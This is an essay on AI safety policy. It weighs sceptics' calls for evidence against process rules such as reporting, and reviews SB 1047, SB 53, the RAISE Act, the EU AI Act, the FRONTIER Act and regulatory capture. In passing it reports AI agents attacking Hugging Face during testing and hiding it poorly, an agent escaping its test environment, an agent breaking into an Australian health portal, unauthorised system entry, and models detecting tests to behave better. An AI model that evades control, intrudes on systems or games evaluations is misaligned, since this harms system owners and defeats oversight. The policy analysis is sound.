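All this is a good reason not to justify a law with a survey median. It is a weaker reason to leave development unrestricted, because Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, and they have no past cases to support that estimate either. A reader raised much the same objection in a comment under the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor can still appeal to the burden of proof, but then the dispute is about which side should lose when nobody knows the risk, and people who never agreed to bear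 that risk can appeal to freedom too. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI, but recommends handling that uncertainty with additional tools that don't require a probability.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the catastrophic risk were negligible. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, proposes resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means preventing most people from obtaining dangerous capabilities.

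The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) compares restricting AI with nuclear nonproliferation. Nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously expensive, but governments could more or less enforce it because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. Developers everywhere know the core techniques, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. A restriction therefore delays the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months. To delay it longer, a government would have to license releases and restrict open models.

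Resilience against cyberattacks would mean finding and repairing weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them, yet they became a core tool of defence. Against engineered pathogens, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Both measures would work whether or not the attacker used AI.

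Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out restrictions, but they want stronger justification the more a measure acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. An emergency order withdrawing a model because criminals might misuse it does all three, whereas a statute on incident reports does hardly any of them. They think voluntary pre-release testing needs relatively little justification by this standard, and they concede that it could give defenders time to prepare if done well.

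Their proposal is weakest on who would carry it out. It needs legislators to fund it and many agencies to cooperate, and they admit that the US federal government is bad at both. If a country rejects restrictions in favour of resilience and nobody builds the resilience, it has neither. Planning to recover also doesn't help if the harm is permanent.

### A higher standard for bigger commitments

Another argument for waiting is that more demanding policies need stronger evidence, whether or not anyone can estimate the risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the central demand of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, including Narayanan, that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". California's governor similarly appealed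 to empirical evidence when he vetoed the safety bill SB 1047. On this view, weak evidence might be enough to justify a registry of models but not a ban.

Bommasani and his co-authors set four milestones. Researchers and officials would list the ways AI could cause harm, study the marginal risk of each, list the possible policies, and draw up a blueprint matching policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues find these goals easy to agree with but too vague to use. They note that the AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks, had already supplied a list of harms before Bommasani's article appeared. The criticism is fair. Unless someone says in advance what evidence would be enough, an opponent of regulation can always ask for more.

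### What restrictions cost

Sunstein says people overlook the harm restrictions cause, and economists have tried to measure it. The classic study is Sam Peltzman's evaluation of the 1962 US law that made drug companies prove their products effective before selling them. In 1973 he concluded that the law had greatly reduced the number of new drugs and had cost patients more than it saved them.

Restrictions on software can do similar harm. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan use the case as a warning. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay that an OpenAI employee published in November 2026, warned that fear of AI improving itself could lead to bans on medical progress and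 neglect of economic growth. The employee has an obvious interest in the outcome, though he writes in a personal capacity and supports laws to keep people in control of AI development.

Economists who have modelled AI itself are less united. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones finds that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who are already well off, and that it is higher if AI also helps people live longer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the damage. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they recommend waiting for evidence, but they would slow adoption in the meantime, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would delay restrictions.

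### When waiting pays

The effective measure from the earlier example also shows what waiting is worth. It costs 2 billion dollars and would prevent a loss of 200 billion if the danger is real. If the probability of that is 2%, acting now is worth

0.02 × 200 − 2 = 2 billion.

Now suppose that a decisive test will be ready in a year. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, as it does 98% of the time, the government never pays for the measure. If the danger is real and hasn't yet struck, the government pays 2 billion, prevents 200 billion and comes out 198 billion ahead. Write *q* for the chance that a real danger strikes within the year. Waiting is then worth

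0.02 × (1 − *q*) × 198 = 3.96 × (1 − *q*) billion.

This exceeds 2 billion as long as *q* is below about 49%. Someone who thinks a real danger would probably take several years to cause harm should wait for the test, even though the measure is worth its cost today.

| Probability that the danger is real | Value of acting now (billion dollars) | Value of waiting if nothing strikes first (billion dollars) | Waiting wins if *q* is below |
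|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1.98 | 100% |
| 2% | 2 | 3.96 | 49% |
| 5% | 8 | 9.9 | 19% |
| 10% | 18 | 19.8 | 9% |

An expert who puts the danger at 10% and one who puts it at 2% would therefore both wait if they thought the chance of harm within the year was 5%, and both act at once if they thought it was 60%. Much of the dispute is about whether harm or evidence will come first, and another survey of how likely catastrophe is would do little to settle that.

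The example makes several assumptions that favour waiting. The test is free, never wrong and ready on time, and the government adopts the measure on the day of the result. The measure also costs no more and works just as well a year later, which is doubtful where preparation is slow. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned in November 2026 that encryption might be at risk, according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*. Banks can't replace their encryption in a day, so they would have to start before anyone had proved that a model could break it.

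The example also assumes that a government that acts now can't recover any of the 2 billion. If it could save half by repealing the measure after a reassuring test, acting now would be worth about 3 billion, and waiting would be better only if *q* were below about 25%. So a measure that expires unless the legislature renews it is easier to justify on limited evidence than a permanent one.

### What the sceptics wrote after the attack

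The Hugging Face attack was the kind of evidence sceptics had asked for, so their reaction to it tests their position. Earlier that month, Narayanan had argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that his framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrived, such as AI systems that keep building better AI systems. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* later complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the attack's implications. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

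In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published a 13,000-word response, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, before a model reaches the public, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity, because they underplayed how uneven its abilities are.

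Their policy proposals have changed too. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies organise themselves, which they see as a key way to slow a "move fast and break things" industry. They can't yet be certain that AI will favour attackers over defenders, but they think the evidence already warrants urgent action, which is the weak form of precaution. In a note posted the same month, Narayanan wrote that regulating fully automated self-improvement is more important and tractable than limiting computing power.

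They still hold their core view that a rogue agent is not catastrophic in itself and that governments should address specific dangers one at a time. They say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. They also claim support for their continuity hypothesis, because agents misbehaved in public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Under this hypothesis, small incidents give warning of large ones, so *q* in the example is low.

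The summer's incidents support the hypothesis, but only for this type of danger. Investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents hid it badly, and many safety researchers expect later agents to learn to reason covertly. A person who uses a model to make a pathogen may give no warning.

We can't infer from Narayanan's change of mind what his sixteen co-authors on the 2024 article now think. Bommasani worked with him on a May 2026 essay about the importance of independent evaluation, which Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance*. The essay predates the attack, but it addresses a weakness in the case for waiting, which is that developers control so much of the evidence.

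### Who produces the evidence

Casper and colleagues focus their reply on this weakness. They agree that policy needs evidence, but they think a government that waits for it will often not get it, because those best placed to produce it have reasons not to. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Casper and colleagues also quote legal guidance warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help a plaintiff. A company that follows such guidance will have fewer records of danger to show a regulator.

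They find bias in academic research too. Large technology companies have funded or employed most computer-science professors at some point. They also say that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research. These ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

In a case from November 2026, Anthropic commissioned METR to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, but that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, saying it might help competitors. *Iron Makes Iron* notes that sceptics then criticised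 the study for a lack of rigour, in large part because of the redactions. Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, but outsiders still can't check the result. They also can't compare it with other companies, because frontier laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research AI performs (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*).

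Waiting for evidence is worth less when developers hide some of it. Suppose the test detects a real danger only half the time because the developer withholds what the testers need. Waiting is then worth at most 0.02 × 0.5 × 198, or 1.98 billion dollars, which is less than the 2 billion from acting now, even if there is no chance of harm during the year.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues argue that industries have exploited calls for evidence before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", although the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green later described a demand for scientific proof as "usually the first reaction of the guilty". He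 had helped to delay regulation as head of research at British American Tobacco.

These precedents show that people can abuse a demand for proof, but not that everyone who makes one is abusing it. By 1965, researchers had been comparing the death rates of smokers and non-smokers for years. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so a person who asks for more evidence may be right that there is little. Another difference is that tobacco companies denied their product was dangerous, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publish warnings about theirs.

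### Rules that produce evidence

The more useful part of the reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules supply the missing understanding.

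They list 15 goals for such rules. Developers would have to register frontier models, including those used only internally, commission outside risk assessments and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. That would change what lawyers advise, because a company with thin records would look worse in court than its rivals.

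A process rule, such as a reporting duty, can make waiting better than acting now. Suppose the duty costs 100 million dollars and raises the test's chance of detecting a real danger from 50% to 90%, and that *q* is 10%. Waiting without the duty is worth about 1.8 billion dollars, which is less than acting now, but waiting with the duty is worth about 3.1 billion, the most of the three options.

Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about burdens by noting that large developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. That is convincing for companies that can afford to train frontier models. Other critics fear that reporting duties will lead to harsher rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers. That may not reassure a sceptic, since David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, now wants an indefinite moratorium. But someone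 who wants policy to follow evidence can hardly object to a reporting duty because it might produce evidence.

### What survives of the sceptical case

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the percentages still stands, because nothing in the reply depends on a forecast of extinction. Their demand for strong evidence before a highly committal policy also stands, and Casper and colleagues largely concede it for substantive rules, which forgo the most benefits. The reply doesn't challenge the case for resilience, and incident reports would help governments decide which hospitals or power grids to protect first.

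The reply defeats the argument that governments should put off disclosure and reporting duties until someone has proved the danger, but Narayanan and Kapoor never made that argument. In their May essay, they listed transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as points of agreement with their opponents.

Mandatory tests before release are harder to classify, because they produce evidence but also block a product's release until the developer passes them. For these tests and any more drastic measure, the answer depends on *q*. A sceptic who asks a government to wait should therefore say which result would change her mind, who will produce it and by when.

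## The case for rules that start with disclosure and tighten later

Because many sceptics accept transparency requirements and audits, some lawmakers propose to start with those and reserve stricter duties for models or developers that cross a stated threshold. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September 2026 that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

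### Why people who disagree can accept the same rule

A threshold rule takes effect only when someone observes a stated capability or event. Its writers must decide in advance what to measure, who measures it, what result triggers the rule and what the rule then requires. For instance, if an outside tester finds that a model can break into a hospital's network without human help, the developer must restrict access to the model until an assessor has approved its safeguards.

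Two experts can support such a rule without agreeing on how likely the capability is. The effective measure in the earlier example was worth its cost if the probability of danger was above 1%. A worried expert who puts the danger at 10% would adopt it today, and a sceptic who puts it at 0.5% would not. Now suppose that a test detects 95% of real dangers and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless models. By Bayes' rule, an expert who started with probability *p* should believe after an alarm that the danger is real with probability

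0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

For the sceptic this is 0.00475 / 0.0545, or about 8.7%.

| Expert | Before the test | After an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Sceptical | 0.5% | 8.7% | 0.03% |

Both experts would want the measure after an alarm, which would put their estimates of the danger above 1%, but not after a clean result, which would put them below it. They can therefore vote for the same rule today while still disagreeing about the danger. The sceptic expects it will probably never apply, and the worried expert expects it to apply if needed.

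This works only if the test is accurate. If it detects just half of the real dangers, a clean result leaves the worried expert at 5.5%, and she will still want the measure. Disclosure duties help because testers who can see a developer's records and past incidents will miss fewer dangers. The experts must also roughly agree on how accurate the test is. A sceptic who thinks it raises an alarm for 60% of harmless models would move only to 0.8% after an alarm and would still reject the measure. But this dispute is much easier to settle than one about extinction, because someone can run the test on models that everyone considers harmless and count the alarms.

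### Too late, gamed or moved

Critics of threshold rules worry first that the trigger will come too late. If a regulator needs nine months to hire testers and write detailed rules, the trigger has to be a capability that models reach at least nine months before the dangerous one. Nobody can reliably estimate the time between the two. A trigger tied to public release would also have missed the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing.

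Developers can also game a threshold. If the threshold is a number, a developer can stop just short of it or train a small model on a large model's outputs. If it is a test result, the model may detect the test and behave better than usual.

Finally, people can move the threshold. Worried experts remember that Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt, and they expect any company that writes its own thresholds to loosen them when they become constraining. Sceptics fear that once a registry and a reporting office exist, a later government will lower the trigger and add duties until companies in effect need a licence.

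Even well-meaning legislators will struggle to define a dangerous capability in a statute. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the release of superintelligence. Its definition includes the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). By then, OpenAI's agents had entered systems without authorisation, and developers were using models to speed up their research. The ban might cover existing models or no models at all, depending on how a court read the remaining criteria.

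Most lawmakers have therefore chosen cruder triggers based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and the developer's revenue or spending. Neither measure shows that a model is dangerous, but a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and an accountant can check the financial figures.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required much more than disclosure. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than 100 million dollars to train. Before training one, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least 500 million dollars in damage.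 Annual outside audits would have begun in 2026. For the most serious violations, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

Eminent researchers disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern machine learning, supported it. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, argued that lawmakers should regulate applications instead of the technology, since the same electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the shutdown requirement and the responsibility for what others did with a model would deter open-source developers, on whom academic researchers depend. In August 2024 Wiener removed a proposed state agency and a criminal penalty for perjury, and lowered the required standard from "reasonable assurance"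 to "reasonable care". Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Li and Ng remained opposed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He complained of a lack of empirical evidence and also objected to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a huge one, while the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model doing routine work. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security.

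Newsom asked Li and two other scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead. Bommasani, who had called for a high evidentiary standard, was one of its two lead writers. Narayanan and Bengio both reviewed a draft, though that doesn't mean they endorsed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would publish information about their models, outside evaluators would get legal protection to check it, and staff could report problems without losing their jobs. Hospitals, firms and others could report harm that appeared after release.

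The authors take no position on any particular bill. They count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm, so a state following them wouldn't have to wait for an accident before acting. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and ask lawmakers to decide what a rule is for before choosing a number. They also want lawmakers to have a way to change the number or replace the metric later.

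Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the duties that produce information and dropped most of those that could stop a release. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars have heavier duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets a maximum fine of 1 million dollars per violation. It does not include the earlier bill's shutdown duty or its ban on unreasonably risky releases, and legislators removed a requirement for annual independent audits from 2030 that had appeared in an intermediate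 draft.

SB 53 kept the trigger that Newsom had criticised almost unchanged, but lawmakers reduced the burden it imposed. A crude trigger matters less if developers who are wrongly included only have to publish a document. That crudeness is still just as serious a problem when the trigger leaves out dangerous models, and SB 53 does nothing about the small, specialised models that concerned Newsom.

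### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes removed the release ban, made revenue above 500 million dollars the main trigger, and cut the maximum fines to 1 million and 3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and added an oversight office in its financial regulator. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

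Illinois then moved back towards SB 1047 with SB 315, passed in 2026, which requires independent audits from 2028. The delay gives developers time to prepare and auditors time to work out how to audit a frontier model, so it is close to what advocates of starting with disclosure have in mind. However, the stricter duty begins on a fixed date, regardless of what models can do by then.

Even disclosure rules can meet strong opposition, as they did in Utah. State representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill requiring published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers, with triggers much like California's. It also required child-protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate after the White House told senators in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable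 bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration was seeking a single national standard at the time, so it may have objected more to a state making the rules than to the rules themselves.

### Binding duties in Europe, voluntary ones in Washington

The European Union's AI Act requires more than the American rules and applies to smaller models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The provider must then test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The provider may argue that the model doesn't carry systemic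 risk despite its size, and the European Commission may designate a smaller model as risky. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops. These provisions partly answer Newsom's complaint, because regulators can consider more than computing power when deciding which models are risky.

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

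| Law | Trigger for the main duties | What the developer must do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and 100 million dollars in training cost | Write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, avoid unreasonable risk, pass annual audits | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and 500 million dollars in revenue | Publish a risk framework, report incidents | 1 million dollars per violation |
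| RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations and 500 million dollars in revenue | Publish a risk framework, report incidents faster | 1 million dollars, then 3 million |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | 3% of turnover or 15 million euros |

The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord partly overlaps with the state laws, but no court can enforce it. A voluntary arrangement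 can show whether a test is practical before a legislature makes it compulsory, but it is least useful for the company that most needs testing, because that company can refuse.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited news that week that an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment, and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Trahan's office. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the tiers as follows.

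| Developer | Who belongs | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical incidents |
| Large | Also has over 50 million dollars in revenue and at least 1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a risk framework, pass an annual compliance audit, report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
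| Very large | Also has over 5 billion dollars in revenue and at least 10 billion in AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed independent verifier |

An auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, and a verifier judges whether the framework is good enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass the audit but fail verification. Fines for breaking these duties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

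To get a licence, a verifier would have to show a new Under Secretary of Commerce that it is independent of the AI industry, and submit its proposed tests and methods. It would then have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften them first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its repairs, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether they were adequate. The public would see a redacted version, but officials could read everything, including the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study.

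Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, likes that several verifiers would compete and improve their methods instead of following one test fixed in law. But competition can also reward leniency if the developer chooses the verifier. Utah's legislators are worried about auditors whom companies select and pay, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The FRONTIER Act counters this with conflict-of-interest rules and a penalty: a verifier loses its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer ignored its advice. The threat of losing the licence has to be credible, because the bill shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

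A harder problem is what the verifier has to decide. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The verifier would need the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can make. Two honest verifiers could examine the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts because one puts the danger at 10% and the other at 0.5%. The bill allows the regulator to set minimum requirements that refer to test results, which could reduce this problem.

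The requirements also get stricter as a company grows, not as its model becomes more dangerous. A start-up with a model that could help design a pathogen would have to file reports but would not need a verifier. This spares newcomers an expensive requirement, and the largest companies probably build the most capable models, but it leaves the gap Newsom pointed out.

The drafters made the thresholds harder to evade by counting the computing power used to modify a model after its original training and by adding up the money of affiliated companies. But the regulator may only raise the thresholds, which gives sceptics who fear creeping regulation what they want. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the regulator will have to ask Congress for a new law.

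### The power to suspend a model

The bill's most drastic power does depend on danger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

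The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the fault before the order is issued, unless the danger leaves no time. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The Secretary must state the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost 10 million dollars per violation per day.

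This gives experts with procedural doubts most of what they could ask for, and it reverses the burden of proof that advocates of affirmative safety want to place on developers. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. LawAI, a legal research institute, had called for legislation because existing emergency powers were not designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process.

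The word "imminent" restrains the Secretary less than it seems to, though. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which, read literally, covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away. A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress is narrower. It would require a near-term danger, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge before halting a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Waiting for the judge would leave a dangerous model in use, but it avoids the FRONTIER Act's risk of keeping a harmless model offline until a hearing.

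### Pre-emption and the right to tighten

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. The first version of the proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. The federal transparency and auditing duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft turned the current floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI refused to treat the draft as a basis for discussion, although two software-industry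 associations supported it.

Trahan and Obernolte responded by narrowing the ban. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning audits and verification, incident reports, or transparency about catastrophic risk, but they would keep their laws on privacy, child safety and consumer protection. The change persuaded Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, to back the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Carson's group called it an improvement that still needed critical changes.

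Federal pre-emption of state laws could undermine a policy of starting mildly and tightening later. California, New York and Illinois have each learned from an earlier bill. If states can no longer add duties and the federal regulator can only raise the thresholds, only Congress can tighten the rules, and it has yet to pass a comprehensive AI safety law. The industry replies that 50 different rulebooks are costly, especially for small firms. The trade group CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

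On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan had not released a full text. Her revision makes it easier to tighten the rules but removes much of what industry stood to gain, because companies that were willing to accept verifiers in exchange for a single rulebook would still have to track legislation in 50 states.

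The House had not voted on the bill by the start of December. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again, and Trump could veto whatever the new majority passes. Keith reported that at a panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected a comprehensive law within a year.

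### Australia and Britain

Australia wants to start with stricter rules. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that frontier developers would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator to enforce these duties. They would also have to adapt to updated standards. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), there was no draft law, and the government had not said which models the rules would cover or when the duties would start. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expected legislation in early 2027.

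The announcement followed an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent in training broke into a government portal for health statistics. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day, The Straits Times reported. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese conceded that the direct consequences were minor. The case is still better evidence for a reporting deadline than a forecast would be, because the government needed the information and didn't get it for months.

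The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set skill requirements for the people who test models and investigate incidents, and its chief executive asked where those people were in the plan.

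Britain has not yet announced a frontier AI bill, and the government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 did not list one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive bill with a single regulator.

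## The objection that the companies asking for rules stand to gain

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for binding rules on frontier AI. This makes many experts suspicious of the rules, since companies seldom ask for laws that hurt them. The suspicion can be right even if nobody is lying, because a chief executive can sincerely fear a technology and still favour, among the possible rules, the one his company can afford and its competitors can't.

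### How a rule can protect the firms it binds

The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this suspicion in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries seek regulation because a government can give them what they can't win by competing, above all protection from newcomers. Economists call this regulatory capture. The few firms that benefit each gain enough to organise for the rule, while the many customers who pay for it each lose too little to fight it. In the early 1930s, for example, American states limited the weight of trucks, officially to protect the roads. Stigler found that the limits tended to be stricter where railways had more business to lose to trucks, even allowing for the quality of the roads.

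A safety rule can keep newcomers out simply by costing every firm the same amount. Suppose, using invented figures, that compliance costs each developer 20 million dollars a year, whatever its size, and that each earns a 10% profit on sales.

| Developer | Annual sales (million dollars) | Profit before the rule (million dollars) | Share of profit that the rule takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 100 | 10 | 200% |
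| Mid-sized | 500 | 50 | 40% |
| Largest | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1% |

The start-up closes, while the largest developer loses 1% of its profit. The developer recovers that loss if the rule keeps out competitors that would have taken more than 1% of its sales.

Exempting small firms reduces the problem. California and New York impose their main duties only on developers with more than 500 million dollars in revenue, so this start-up would be exempt from them. But Lawfare notes that start-ups say such exemptions don't spare them the burden. That is plausible for a growing firm, since in this example the cost of complying would take 40% of its profit as soon as it passed the threshold. The objection applies less to the FRONTIER Act's requirement to retain a verifier, because it would cover only developers with over 5 billion dollars in revenue.

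Capture can also produce a weak rule. An industry that expects a ban or many lawsuits may ask for reporting duties to prevent them. Some critics think Anthropic's proposals would crush start-ups, and others think they would barely affect Anthropic. Both could be right, because in the example the same 20 million dollars has both effects.

### Amodei's plan to slow down
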